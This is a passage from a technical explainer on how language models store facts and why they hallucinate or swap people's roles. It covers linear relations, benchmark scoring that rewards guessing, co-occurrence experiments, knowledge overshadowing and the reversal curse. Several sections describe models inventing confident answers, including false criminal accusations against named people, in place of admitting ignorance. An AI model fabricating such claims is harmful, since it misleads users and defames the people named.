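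Models decline some kinds of question more readily than others. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters about invented entities, using 200 questions for each of 15 relations. The only right response was to decline.

The researchers suspected that the answer would depend on how regular the relation is inside the model. For some relations, a single formula comes close to converting the activation for any entity into the activation for its attribute:

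attribute ≈ W · entity + b

Here *W* is a table of numbers and *b* is a vector, both the same for every pair in the relation. Such a relation is called linear. Lu and colleagues fitted the formula on some real pairs, such as landmarks and their countries, and tested it on others. They scored linearity by how much closer the formula brought the entity's vector to the direction of the correct attribute's vector.

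The more linear a relation was, the more often the models made up an answer instead of declining. The correlation was between 0.58 and 0.84, depending on the model, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. It also held in a much larger model with 123 billion parameters, at 0.58. One model said that Tedoso Hall, an invented building, was in the United States. The link between landmarks and countries is highly linear, which may make it easy to compute a plausible country for any building, real or not.

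This resembles how relation heads supply plausible answers regardless of the name. However, Lu and colleagues found only a correlation and did not alter the models to test the cause. Relations also differ in how many likely answers they have, which alone may make a country easier to guess than a company's chief executive.

It is not yet known whether the relation "was convicted of" is linear. It also differs from the landmark example because every landmark is in some country, so even a wrong guess is the right kind of answer. Most people have never been convicted of a crime, so any crime the model fills in for them is a false accusation.

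### Why guessing pays

Companies could train chatbots to decline to answer more often, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests used to compare finished models discourage this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining. Nine of the ten widely used tests they reviewed gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth gave partial credit, but it might still score such a reply below a flawed answer.

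Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in the question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the model's answer has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score is:

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

The expected score for guessing is above zero only when *p*, the probability that the guess is right, is greater than the stated threshold *t*. Suppose the model assigns a 30 percent probability to Quill having been convicted of fraud. Under ordinary scoring, accusing her would score 0.3 points on average, and declining to answer would score zero. With a threshold of 90 percent, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so the accusation would score −6 on average.

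The argument shows which behaviour the tests reward, but not how far companies train their models to maximise those scores. A threshold would also do little to stop false answers in which the model is highly confident. The 82 percent in the earlier example is the probability of "fraud" once the sentence already contains "was convicted of", not the model's confidence that the person was convicted. But if a mistaken association raised that confidence to 95 percent, the accusation would pass even the 90 percent threshold.

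Some newer tests do penalise wrong answers. One of these, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from law and health to software. When the testing firm Artificial Analysis announced it in November 2025, it reported that all but three models were more likely to give a false answer than a correct one. The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right. A model that got 60 of 100 questions right, got 10 wrong and declined the other 30 would have a rate of 10 out of 40, or 25 percent.

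Rates have fallen for some models. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51 percent at its highest effort setting, down from 92 percent for its predecessor. In October, the firm removed questions that had become too easy, so those figures aren't directly comparable with the current ones in *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Two of Google's Gemini 4 models now have the lowest rate, 4 percent. A small model, LFM3-1.7B, has the next lowest, 8 percent, so a low rate doesn't require broad knowledge.

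A model with broad knowledge can still give wrong answers to a large share of the questions it fails to get right. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79 percent, and a net score of 67. If the net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, the model answered about 12 percent of the questions wrongly, which is more than half of the 21 percent it failed to get right. It makes few errors overall because it can answer most questions, but it often guesses when it can't. For a local reporter about whom the model has stored little, how often it guesses when it can't answer may matter more than its overall error rate.

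## Training experiments in which word frequency replaces fact

If a chatbot says from memory that Mara Quill committed fraud, its weights may hold that false statement or just a strong link between her name and the word "fraud", depending on its training. Researchers have investigated this by counting words in the training texts of open models, and by training models on invented facts, which let the researchers control every training sentence.

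### Counting words in the training data

Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, studied GPT-J and three smaller open models trained on the Pile, a public collection of text. For each factual question, they counted the documents that contained both the entity in the question and a possible answer. For example, GPT-J answered that Google owned Bell Labs. The correct answer was Nokia, but "Bell Labs" appeared with "Google" in 5,167 documents and with "Nokia" in only 1,744. In 38 percent of GPT-J's errors, the wrong answer appeared with the entity more often than the right one.

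Co-occurrence often leads to the right answer. When the candidates were all of the right type, such as cities for a question about a capital, choosing the one that appeared most often with the entity was correct for about 60 percent of the facts. GPT-J did no better. Kang and Choi tried to reduce GPT-J's reliance on co-occurrence by fine-tuning it on facts with low co-occurrence. It memorised more of the rare facts in that set but hardly improved on facts outside it.

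Later studies found similar errors. According to *Popular but Wrong* (2025), 20 to 40 percent of models' wrong answers appeared with the question's entity more often than the right answer did. In an example from *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025), a model was asked which academic society elected "computer scientist Sarita Vikram Adve" in 2020, and it named the wrong one. On a measure of how often two terms appear together, that society's link to "computer scientist" was about eight times as strong as the right answer's. Her job description apparently influenced the answer more than her name did. In a question about Quill and a fraud trial, the words "fraud trial" could likewise influence the answer more than Quill's name.

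These results are correlations, and rare facts may be hard to learn for other reasons. *Rewriting History* (2025) therefore changed the training documents themselves and retrained models from saved checkpoints. Adding documents that mentioned both the entity and the answer improved accuracy on those facts in every case and had little effect on other facts. But a document that mentions both Canada and Ottawa often states that Ottawa is the capital, so the model could have learned either the fact itself or only that the two words appear together.

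### Invented countries

Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, designed an experiment to separate word co-occurrence from factual association. They invented 20 countries, gave each a capital, and made each capital famous for an animal. Copperton, for example, is the capital of Andoria and famous for its lion. They wrote these facts in two ways and fine-tuned separate copies of LLaMA 3 8B, LLaMA 3 70B and Gemma 7B on each version.

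The Narrative text states each fact directly in ten different wordings, such as "The capital city of Andoria is Copperton" and "Copperton serves as the capital of Andoria".

The Referencing text never directly states that Copperton is the capital of Andoria. One type of passage gives Copperton and three randomly chosen cities a colour each, and the colours change from passage to passage. If Copperton is green, for example, the passage ends with the statement that the capital city of Andoria is green. The other passages are multiple-choice questions in which the answer is only a letter.

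A model learns different things from the two texts. To predict "Copperton" at the end of a Narrative sentence, it only has to make that word more probable after "Andoria" and "capital". To predict "green" in the colour passage, it has to retrieve Copperton from its weights and then find Copperton's colour in the passage. A link between "Andoria" and "green" is useless, because the next passage may use another colour.

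Zhang, Li and Wu describe the Referencing text as free of co-occurrence because all four cities appear equally often with Andoria within a passage. But if the other three cities changed from passage to passage, Copperton would still appear with Andoria most often overall. A better description is that co-occurrence in this text doesn't help the model predict the final word.

### The comparison ratio and the negation ratio

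Zhang, Li and Wu used two ratios to test what the models had learned. In these formulas, p(word | text) is the probability that the word comes next after the text:

- comparison ratio = p(Copperton | "The capital city of Andoria is") / p(another city | "The capital city of Andoria is")
- negation ratio = p(Copperton | "The capital city of Andoria is") / p(Copperton | "The capital city of Andoria is not")

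A high comparison ratio means that the model assigns the right city a higher probability than other cities. This could be because it has learned the fact or because "Copperton" often follows "Andoria". The negation ratio distinguishes these explanations. Adding "not" leaves "capital" and "Andoria" in place, so a model that relies only on co-occurrence should give "Copperton" almost the same probability with or without it, and the ratio should be close to 1. A model that has learned the fact should make "Copperton" much less probable after "is not", so the ratio should be well above 1.

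The table shows the logarithms of the ratios, so a value of 0 corresponds to a ratio of 1.

| Model | Comparison, Narrative | Comparison, Referencing | Negation, Narrative | Negation, Referencing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B | 13.6 | 2.1 | 0.003 | 3.4 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 16.9 | 6.5 | 0.0002 | 2.3 |
| Gemma 7B | 22.1 | 4.5 | 0.0003 | 1.6 |

If these are natural logarithms, LLaMA 3 8B assigned the right capital about 800,000 times the probability of another city after Narrative training, yet adding "not" lowered the capital's probability by only 0.3 percent. After Referencing training, the right capital was only about 8 times as probable as another city, but its probability was about 30 times as high after "is" as after "is not". A model's confidence in an answer is therefore a poor measure of whether it has learned the fact.

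The same models responded to "not" after training on the Referencing text, which, like the Narrative text, contained no negated sentences. This makes it less likely that the models had learned the fact from the Narrative text and simply handled "not" badly.

The negation ratio would be harder to interpret for crimes. "Mara Quill was not convicted of fraud" is true, but a sentence that starts "Tobias Renn was not convicted of" would probably continue with a crime that prosecutors had charged him with. A better test might change the verb. Researchers could divide the probability of "fraud" after "was convicted of" by its probability after "reported on", once for Quill and once for Renn. Renn's ratio should be much higher than Quill's if the model had learned that Renn was convicted of fraud and Quill reported on it, but the ratios should be similar if it had learned only that both names often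 appear with "fraud".

### Questions that need more than the next word

Zhang, Li and Wu also tested whether the models could use what they had learned. Direct questions asked for a capital or an animal. Comparison questions asked, for example, which of two cities' famous animals runs faster. Two-step questions combined two facts, as in "Which animal is the capital city of Andoria famous for?" The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

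| Model and training text | Direct | Comparison | Two-step |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B, Narrative | 100 | 65.0 | 38.8 |
| LLaMA 3 8B, Referencing | 100 | 84.0 | 92.5 |
| LLaMA 3 70B, Narrative | 100 | 61.0 | 35.0 |
| LLaMA 3 70B, Referencing | 97.5 | 94.0 | 91.2 |
| Gemma 7B, Narrative | 100 | 55.0 | 36.2 |
| Gemma 7B, Referencing | 95.0 | 68.0 | 81.2 |

After training on the Narrative text, Gemma scored little better on the comparison questions than the roughly 50 percent expected from guessing between two answers. If the test had included only direct questions, the Narrative text would have seemed to work perfectly. The larger LLaMA model did no better than the smaller one on either kind of harder question.

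Referencing training also improved the answers to reversed questions and raised LLaMA 3 8B's multiple-choice score from 58.2 to 98.8 percent. The multiple-choice result is weak evidence because the Referencing text included multiple-choice questions, and the researchers warn that training on the same format makes a near-perfect score automatic. The two-step questions are better evidence because neither text contained any.

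The Referencing text may still have taught the models a skill as well as facts. Working out the colour of Andoria's capital takes two steps, much like working out its animal. Researchers could test this by training a model on Narrative text about Andoria and Referencing text about the other countries. If the model then answered two-step questions about Andoria well, practice with such steps would explain at least part of the improvement.

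Co-occurrence pointed to the right answer in this experiment because each country had only one capital, but in Quill's articles it would link fraud to both Quill and Renn.

### Where the models stored what they learned

To find out which layers held the new information, Zhang, Li and Wu reset layers' weights to their values before fine-tuning, which removed whatever fine-tuning had added there. They reset more and more layers, starting from the first, and then repeated the test starting from the last.

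After Narrative training, answers to direct questions depended mainly on changes in the middle layers, while multiple-choice answers depended on changes in the lowest third. After Referencing training, both kinds of answer depended on the lowest third. The researchers concluded that the middle layers had stored co-occurrence and the lower layers had stored the facts. This fits Geva and colleagues' finding that early layers add information about an entity to its name.

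The division isn't fixed, however. When the researchers allowed only the lowest third of the layers to change during Narrative training, LLaMA 3 8B's score on two-step questions barely moved, from 38.8 to 40.5 percent. They suggest that co-occurrence is so easy to learn that the lower layers store it if no other layers can. So tracing an association between Quill and fraud to a model's lower layers wouldn't by itself show that the model had stored it as a fact.

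### Two ways to improve the training

One remedy is to rewrite facts as Referencing text. The other, active forgetting, keeps the ordinary text but interrupts the training:

1. Fine-tune the model on the text as usual.
2. Reset the upper two-thirds of the layers to their earlier weights.
3. Fine-tune the whole model on the same text again.

After the first step, the model already predicts the text about as well as possible from co-occurrence alone. The training algorithm has almost no errors left to correct, so further training does little to teach the model the facts properly. The reset removes much of what the model learned about co-occurrence, so the errors return. The lower layers keep what they have learned about the facts and can learn more in the second round.

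With the invented countries, active forgetting raised LLaMA 3 8B's two-step score from 38.8 to 51.2 percent, still far below the 92.5 percent from Referencing text. Zhang, Li and Wu then used real material, namely facts recently added to Wikipedia (from the MQuAKE-T test set) and 1,000 documents of Wikipedia text (from the 2WikiMultiHopQA set). The table shows the percentage of correct answers to questions that combine several facts.

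| Training | MQuAKE-T, 8B | MQuAKE-T, 70B | Wikipedia documents, 8B | Wikipedia documents, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.4 | 49.7 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Ordinary text | 61.3 | 77.9 | 30.9 | 37.3 |
| Ordinary text, lowest third of layers only | 59.6 | 74.9 | 30.1 | 34.4 |
| Ordinary text with active forgetting | 66.2 | 80.1 | 33.0 | 38.6 |
| Referencing text | 74.6 | 85.7 | Not reported | Not reported |

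Active forgetting helped least with the Wikipedia documents, the material closest to a news archive. It added 2.1 points for the smaller model and 1.3 for the larger one. Scores typically varied by 0.6 to 0.7 points between repeated runs.

Referencing text worked better, but someone has to identify the facts before rewriting them. For Quill's articles, a developer might write a passage in which Quill wears a red coat and Renn a green one, ending with the statement that the person convicted of fraud wore green. The developer must already know that Renn was the one convicted. If a language model wrote the passage and confused Quill with Renn, a model trained on it would learn the false accusation against Quill more thoroughly than it would from the original articles. Neither remedy has been tested in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns most of what it stores.

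### When a common pattern hides a rare fact

A model may also learn a rare fact but answer with a more common one. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that answered "Kim Jong Un" when asked for a famous singer in North Korea, because the words "North Korea" outweighed the word "singer".

They studied pairs of statement types that share most of their words but have different answers. One type is common in the training text and the other rare. An error occurs when the model gives the common answer to the rare question. The study uses four quantities:

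- Relative popularity, *P*, is the number of common statements divided by the number of rare ones.
- Relative length, *L*, is the length of the whole rare question divided by the length of the part that sets it apart. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", only "singer" sets the question apart, so *L* is 7/1 = 7.
- Model size, *S*, is the size of the model, from millions to billions of parameters.
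- The relative hallucination rate, *R*, is the probability of the common answer where it is wrong, divided by its probability where it is right.

Zhang, Li and colleagues trained models from scratch on artificial sequences of tokens, changing one of *P*, *L* and *S* at a time. They found that *R* rose in a straight line with the logarithm of each:

- *R* = α · log(*P*/*P*₀)
- *R* = β · log(*L*/*L*₀)
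- *R* = γ · log(*S*/*S*₀)

The Greek letters and the values marked with a zero are constants fitted to the results. Suppose α is 0.15, *P*₀ is 1 and the logarithm is natural. If the common statements outnumber the rare ones 10 to 1, *R* is about 0.35, and each further tenfold increase adds the same amount, so *R* is about 0.69 at 100 to 1 and 1.04 at 1,000 to 1. That last value would mean that the model preferred the common answer more strongly where it was wrong than where it was right, so the law probably breaks down somewhere beyond the tested range, which ended at 100 to 1.

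The researchers also fine-tuned models on invented statements in ordinary language, such as statements about events, times and places, and used the law to predict the models' errors. The predictions were off by 8 percent on average, equivalent to predicting a rate of 54 percent when the actual rate is 50. None of these errors required false statements in the training text.

Their mathematical explanation is less conclusive. Their upper limit on the model's error for the common statements includes the term √(log(1/δ)/(2*m*)), where *m* is the number of common statements and δ sets the level of confidence. Quadrupling *m* halves this term, so the model should learn the common pattern more reliably. But the formula doesn't show that the model will apply the pattern to the rare statements.

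Some examples from larger models look like role confusion. When someone asked DeepSeek-V3 who wrote a paper called "Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures", it named Kaplan, who had written a better-known paper on scaling laws. The surrounding text can also change a model's answer without any change in training. When a short question described a dead cat in Schrödinger's box, GPT-4o correctly gave it no chance of being alive, but it answered 50 percent when a longer description of the experiment surrounded the word "dead". A single mention that Quill reported a fraud might similarly have little influence in a long article about it. The researchers selected these individual answers, so they don't show how often such errors occur.

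### A whistleblower among offenders

The law may also apply to scandals. Suppose nine employees of an invented company, Dorrin, paid bribes, and a tenth, Lena Marsh, reported them. The training text has the same number of statements about each of the ten. Nine names then lead to the answer "paid bribes" and one leads to "reported the bribes", so *P* is 9. With the invented constants above, *R* would be about 0.33. If the model correctly answered "paid bribes" for the offenders 90 percent of the time, it would wrongly give that answer for Marsh about 30 percent of the time.

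The wording of the question should matter too. In "What did Marsh do in the Dorrin bribery scandal?" only one word in nine refers to her. A question that also mentioned her job and her call to the police would have a lower *L* and should lead to fewer accusations, although someone who already knew those details wouldn't need to ask.

Something like this may have happened to Brian Hood, whose name appeared in coverage of a bribery affair in which several people were accused. Researchers could test this by training models on versions of the Dorrin scandal with different numbers of offenders. Accusations against Marsh should become more frequent as offenders are added and less frequent as statements about her are added. The explanation would be wrong if the frequency of these accusations depended only on how often her name appears near "bribery."

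The hypothesis explains Quill's case less well. The trial she covered had one reporter and one offender, so *P* would be 1 and the common answer would have no advantage. The hypothesis could still apply if the model had learned a broader pattern from many other trials, because most people whom crime reports discuss by name may be suspects or offenders. No one has measured *P* for that pattern in real training data, and the researchers acknowledge that such counts are difficult because people can phrase the same fact in many ways.

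### Reducing the influence of the common answer

*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* also proposes a remedy, called CoDA, that works while the model is answering and requires no new training. The software hides one word of the question at a time and checks how the probabilities of possible answers change. If they barely change, the model was probably neglecting the hidden word. The software then scores the main candidates:

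score = log p(answer | full question) − log p(answer | question with the word hidden)

Suppose the model gives "paid" a probability of 0.6 and "reported" 0.2 for the question about Marsh. With her name hidden, the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.05. The score for "paid" is log(0.6/0.7), about −0.15, and the score for "reported" is log(0.2/0.05), about 1.39. The software therefore selects "reported", although the model gave "paid" three times the probability.

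This works only if the model has stored something about Marsh. If it hasn't, hiding her name should change the probabilities very little, and the scores give no good reason to choose either answer.

The largest gains on the three main tests were:

- On a test that asks for proverbs with an unusual ending, Llama 2 7B's score rose from 28.8 to 41.9 percent.
- On questions about documents in which the researchers had replaced the true answer with another name, the same model's score rose from 8.5 to 26.8 percent.
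- On the researchers' own overshadowing test, Mistral 7B's score rose from 21.6 to 49.5 percent.

Other gains were as small as 5.5 points. Even with CoDA, the models got more than half the answers wrong in all three cases. The method did little damage elsewhere, as Llama 2's scores on five general tests changed by at most 2.2 points in either direction. None of the tests asked about people's roles in a crime.

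### Larger models and longer training

The law's most surprising claim is that larger models make this error more often. *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024) had already found the same trend in five open models with up to 7 billion parameters. The researchers attribute the trend to larger models compressing text more efficiently and so absorbing rare facts into common patterns.

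A theoretical study points the other way. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, considered a large collection of claims in which a few randomly chosen ones are true. The model sees every true claim during training and must later accept those and reject the rest. They proved that if the model accepts all the true claims but retains only *B* units of information per fact, it must also accept a share of the false ones:

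share of false claims accepted ≥ e^(−*B*)

The units are nats, each about 1.44 bits. With 3 nats per fact, the model accepts at least 5 percent of the false claims, and with 7 nats, at least 0.09 percent. A model with more room per fact can therefore make fewer errors, and larger models handled the tradeoff better in the study's experiments. The theory assumes facts are random, so it can't predict whether a model would accept an accusation against Quill more readily than one against a stranger.

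Both results may be true, because a larger model can store more facts overall but still tend to give the common answer whenever two similar statements compete. The tests with invented countries don't clearly support either trend, since the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter models did about equally badly after Narrative training.

More training may help where a larger model doesn't. In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on transcripts of conversations with children, which included descriptions of the scene. They gave each word two unrelated tokens, one for scene descriptions and one for speech, so the model had to learn that the two tokens for "book" belonged together. They then measured how much better the model predicted a spoken word when the matching object was in the scene.

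At first, this benefit was greatest for words whose two tokens had often appeared together, and co-occurrence explained more and more of the differences between words. Later, co-occurrence explained less, although the benefit kept growing. The transformers apparently learned co-occurrence first and then something more general, while the LSTM, an older type of network, never got past the first stage. Switching off the attention heads that carried information from the scene to the spoken word made predictions clearly worse, while switching off the same number of random heads had almost no effect.

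This result is encouraging, but it is only indirect evidence about accusations because the task was to match words to objects in the current scene, not to recall who committed a crime. The models may also still have used co-occurrence, although it explained less than before.

It may also depend on the text. After Narrative training, the model could already predict every sentence from co-occurrence, so it had little more to learn from the same sentences. Conversations vary much more, and a model that relied on co-occurrence alone would keep making errors that training could correct. If this explains the difference, models should learn the roles of famous people better than those of local reporters. Thousands of varied texts about a celebrity would expose a wrong association, but a few dozen articles with Quill's byline might not.

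### Tests on newer models

Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, tested a related bias in 22 open models and several commercial ones. They gave each model multiple-choice questions and changed only the wrong options. All three wrong options were more famous than the right answer in one version and less famous in another, measured by Wikipedia page views.

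Their headline result is a strong correlation between choosing a famous option and being wrong, but the design partly guarantees it. If every wrong option is more famous than the right one, every error is a choice of something more famous. Comparing accuracy between the two versions is more informative:

| Model | Wrong options more famous | Wrong options less famous |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 45.5% | 44.9% |
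| Qwen2.5 7B | 42.0% | 41.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.7% | 67.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.4% | 64.6% |

Famous wrong options made no real difference to the two small open models, but they lowered the commercial models' scores by about 9 points. The bias evidently didn't disappear in stronger models, though the two commercial models date from 2025 and their makers have since released better ones. Fame also differs from co-occurrence, because an answer can be famous without ever appearing near the name of the person in the question.

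In the study's last version, the right answer was always "None of the above", which makes it closer to asking which crime an innocent person committed. On average, the models chose that answer only 11 percent of the time and the most famous option 34 percent of the time. Some models did much better, and DeepSeek-V2-Lite was right 69 percent of the time on one set of questions.

*Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026), a benchmark from November, reports widespread drops in image-processing models' performance on questions that contradict what usually appears together.

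## Why a fact learned in one direction fails in the other

Training teaches a language model to predict later words from earlier ones, so what it learns depends on word order, unlike a count of how often "Quill" and "fraud" appear together. A model that can produce a description from a name may therefore be unable to produce the name from the description. Researchers call this failure the reversal curse.

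### Invented celebrities and real parents

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 and Llama models on invented facts about people, for example that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time". The name always came before the description for 30 people and after it for another 30. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings. Facts about a third group appeared in both orders, so that the models could learn that such statements can be reversed.

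When a question followed the order used in training, the largest GPT-3 model gave the right name for 96.7 percent of the descriptions and the right description for 50 percent of the names. The second score is lower partly because a description is harder to match word for word. When the question reversed the order, the scores were 0.1 and 0 percent. In reversed questions, the models gave the right name no higher probability than a random one. Larger models and more training documents didn't help.

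Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 about the parents of 1,000 real celebrities. It named the parent 79 percent of the time and correctly answered, for example, that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer. For the pairs GPT-4 had supplied, they then gave it the parent's name and asked for a child. Accuracy on these pairs fell from 100 percent to 33 percent, even with ten attempts at each.

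This test is weaker evidence about the cause, because the researchers didn't know how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training text. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-4 to avoid questions about private individuals. But Llama models without such training showed a similar gap.

The failure disappears when the statement is in the prompt. Given the fact and three worked examples, GPT-3 models of every size reversed 97 to 100 percent of the statements. The reversal curse is therefore a problem of memory and can't explain a reading error such as the one about the Herald's designer.

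### Order and meaning

Training a model on "A is B" changes its weights so that A makes B more probable. Nothing in the sentence requires the model to predict A from B. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026) shows this mathematically for a one-layer model that starts from zero and trains on a two-token text. The probability of the second token after the first approaches 1, while the probability of the first after the second stays at 1 divided by the size of the vocabulary, the same as a random guess.

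Alternatively, the model might not have learned that "father of" and "son of" are opposites. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, tested the two explanations separately by training small models from scratch on invented families. If the text stated that A is the father of B, they asked "Who is the son of A?" This question requires the opposite relation but keeps the names in their original order. At best, the models got 95 percent or more of these questions right, but they did much worse when the names changed places. Zhu and colleagues conclude that word order is the main cause.

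The models' high scores don't always show that they learned what "father" and "son" mean. With 2,000 families in the training text, models that did well on these questions still failed almost completely when the prompt introduced new people and asked for the same inference. They may have answered the earlier questions from a stored link between two names, without using the relation. With more families, the models became much better at completing such sentences about new people.

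### A binding problem in the weights

Binding IDs match people to attributes within one text. Wang and Sun (2025) argue in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* that the reversal curse occurs because models have trouble connecting what they learn about the same person across many texts.

The first experiment represented each invented person with a unique vector instead of a name. Each of the 12 relations also had its own vector, and the relations formed six pairs of opposites. The models trained on facts about one group of people in both directions and facts about another group in only one. They were then tested on the second group's facts in the missing direction.

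Ordinary transformers did well at reversing facts, with mean reciprocal ranks between 0.81 and 0.98. This measure averages 1 divided by the rank of the right answer, so a model that always ranked it second would score 0.5. Wang and Sun then gave each person a two-token name, like a first name and a surname, and trained the models to predict the names. Accuracy on reversed facts was 0.0 percent, regardless of the number of layers. Transformers can evidently learn to reverse facts, but something about having to use names prevents it.

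Wang and Sun propose two causes. One is inconsistency, where the model represents the same person differently as the subject of a fact and as its object. In "Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone", the model reads the name of Tom, the subject, in its lower layers and predicts Mary, the object, in its upper layers. When asked "Who is Mary Stone's husband?", the model starts from Mary's name in its lower layers, but training on that sentence may have stored nothing about Tom with her name there.

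The other cause is entanglement, in which learning about one person disturbs what the model has stored about another. The lower layers build a person's vector by adding up columns of weights, and the name determines how much of each column to use. Let α and β be these amounts for two people, *a* and *b*, and let *g* be the change to each person's vector that would reduce the model's error. With a step size of η, training changes the vector for *a* by:

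Δ*a* = η · (α·α) · *g*ₐ + η · (α·β) · *g*_b

The second term is a change intended for *b*. If α·α is 1, α·β is 0.3, and the two intended changes are equally large, the vector for *a* moves 0.3 times as far in the direction meant for *b* as in the direction meant for *a*. The formula covers one layer and treats the amounts as fixed, but in a deeper model the distortions accumulate.

### Designs that overcame the failure

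To remove the inconsistency, Wang and Sun changed what the model predicts. Their design is based on the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), in which a model predicts an internal representation instead of a word:

1. A recognition module turns each name into a vector.
2. A second module takes the vectors for "Tom Smith" and "wife" and predicts a vector for the answer.
3. Training moves the prediction towards the vector that the recognition module produces for "Mary Stone" and away from the vectors for other people in the same batch.

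Mary now has the same kind of vector whether the question names her or she is the answer. Models built this way could answer reversed questions, but deeper models did so less well. Performance also fell when more people shared each first name and surname. With 20 people per name, some of the deeper models scored close to zero. Both results fit the entanglement explanation.

Making the layers wider helped a little, but replacing part of the recognition module with a memory layer helped much more. A memory layer has a very large number of units but uses only a few at a time, so different names share few of them. The wider module had almost as many effective weights as the memory layer, so extra capacity doesn't explain the difference. But adding memory layers to an ordinary transformer didn't fix the reversal curse, which suggests that separating people is useful only once the model represents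 each of them consistently.

Wang and Sun also applied the design to arithmetic. If a model has stored that X is 5, Y is 3 and X plus Y equals Z, it has to go from the sum back to Z to work out that Z is 8. Each test problem contained hundreds or thousands of facts, and the answer was three steps away from the known values. Their model solved these problems from its weights better than o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro did with the facts in their context.

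These designs depend on knowledge the researchers built in by hand. They had to specify where in the network a person's representation forms, and the memory layer relied on every name belonging to exactly one person. News text doesn't meet that condition because it refers to one person in several ways, and two people can share a name. Wang and Sun acknowledge that their memory layer would hinder learning when one concept has several names.

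### Reversed and masked text

A simpler remedy is to change the training text. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024) describes training a model on each text twice, once normally and once in reverse. The reversal keeps names intact, so "Mara Quill reported on Tobias Renn" becomes "Tobias Renn on reported Mara Quill". This raised accuracy on invented facts from 0 percent to between 70 and 100 percent, and reversing text during pretraining didn't harm ordinary prediction.

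Adding reversed copies of facts to the training text gives the model the missing direction rather than teaching it to work that direction out. In *RECALL* (2025), an eight-layer transformer trained on a set of facts and the correct reversals of half of them couldn't reverse the other half. It scored 100 percent when the training text also included a reversed copy of every fact.

Other methods hide words and train the model to restore them. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) trained Llama models this way, which made correct answers more likely. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested the method on invented celebrities. Gemma 3 4B, trained to reproduce a sentence after seeing a copy with words hidden, answered 45 percent of the reversed questions correctly. BERT-Large, which can read in both directions, answered 86.4 percent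 correctly. When the researchers never hid the name that the reversed question asked for, both models scored zero.

Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the activations for a fact and its reversal. These were far apart, and a linear classifier couldn't tell whether a difference in activations was between a fact and its reversal or between a fact and certain other facts. In Gemma, it couldn't even tell reversals from unrelated facts. The model had apparently stored the two directions separately, although the classifier might have missed a more complicated connection between them.

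In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama model with 1 billion parameters without using reversed facts. The training sentences included "The name of Alice's husband is Bob", "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob". The model then correctly answered about half of the questions like "Who is Bob's wife?" Accuracy was highest for one-token names, at nearly 100 percent, and only 10 percent for three-token names.

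The model sometimes answered that the wife of Bob is Bob, because it had learned to copy the name in the question. When trained on one version of the text, it did this about 60 percent of the time. A similar shortcut could cause role confusion by leading a model to answer "Quill" when asked whose crimes Quill reported.

### Newer models

Models released since 2023 still show the effect. Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned five models on facts in one direction and tested each model in both directions. Three of the models predict text from left to right. The other two, LLaDA and Dream, are masked diffusion models, which start with the words hidden and can predict them in any order. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The general facts come from the T-REx collection, and the last column is for models that learned the parent-to-child direction.

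| Model | Type | General facts, trained direction | General facts, reversed | Parents and children, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B | Diffusion | 92.3 | 81.5 | 48.3 |
| Dream 7B | Diffusion | 83.0 | 35.0 | 50.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Left to right | 87.3 | 2.8 | 15.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Left to right | 89.8 | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | Left to right | 100.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 |

Diffusion models can also fail in the reverse direction. *DiffER* (2026) found that one performed very poorly on direct reversal questions, and attributed this partly to training that hides pieces of a name separately. Its remedy is to hide whole names and balance the two directions in the training data.

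The gap is much smaller for facts that large commercial models learned in pretraining. When Calderon and colleagues asked GPT-5 about Wikipedia facts it had stored, it recalled 82.9 percent in the order of the source text and 74 percent in reverse. When it reasoned in writing before answering, the gap narrowed from 9 points to 2. In multiple-choice tests, none of the 13 models did clearly worse on reversed questions, so they could often recognise an answer that they couldn't produce. Well-known facts probably appear in both orders somewhere in the training text, which may hide the problem, while a local reporter's career may appear in only one order.

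### Quill and Renn from both ends

The reversal curse seems at first to contradict a simple explanation of role confusion. The explanation is that a model stores only an association between Quill and Renn, without recording who reported on whom, so it can easily swap the reporter and the offender. Such an association would work equally well from either name, but the reversal curse shows that associations often work from only one.

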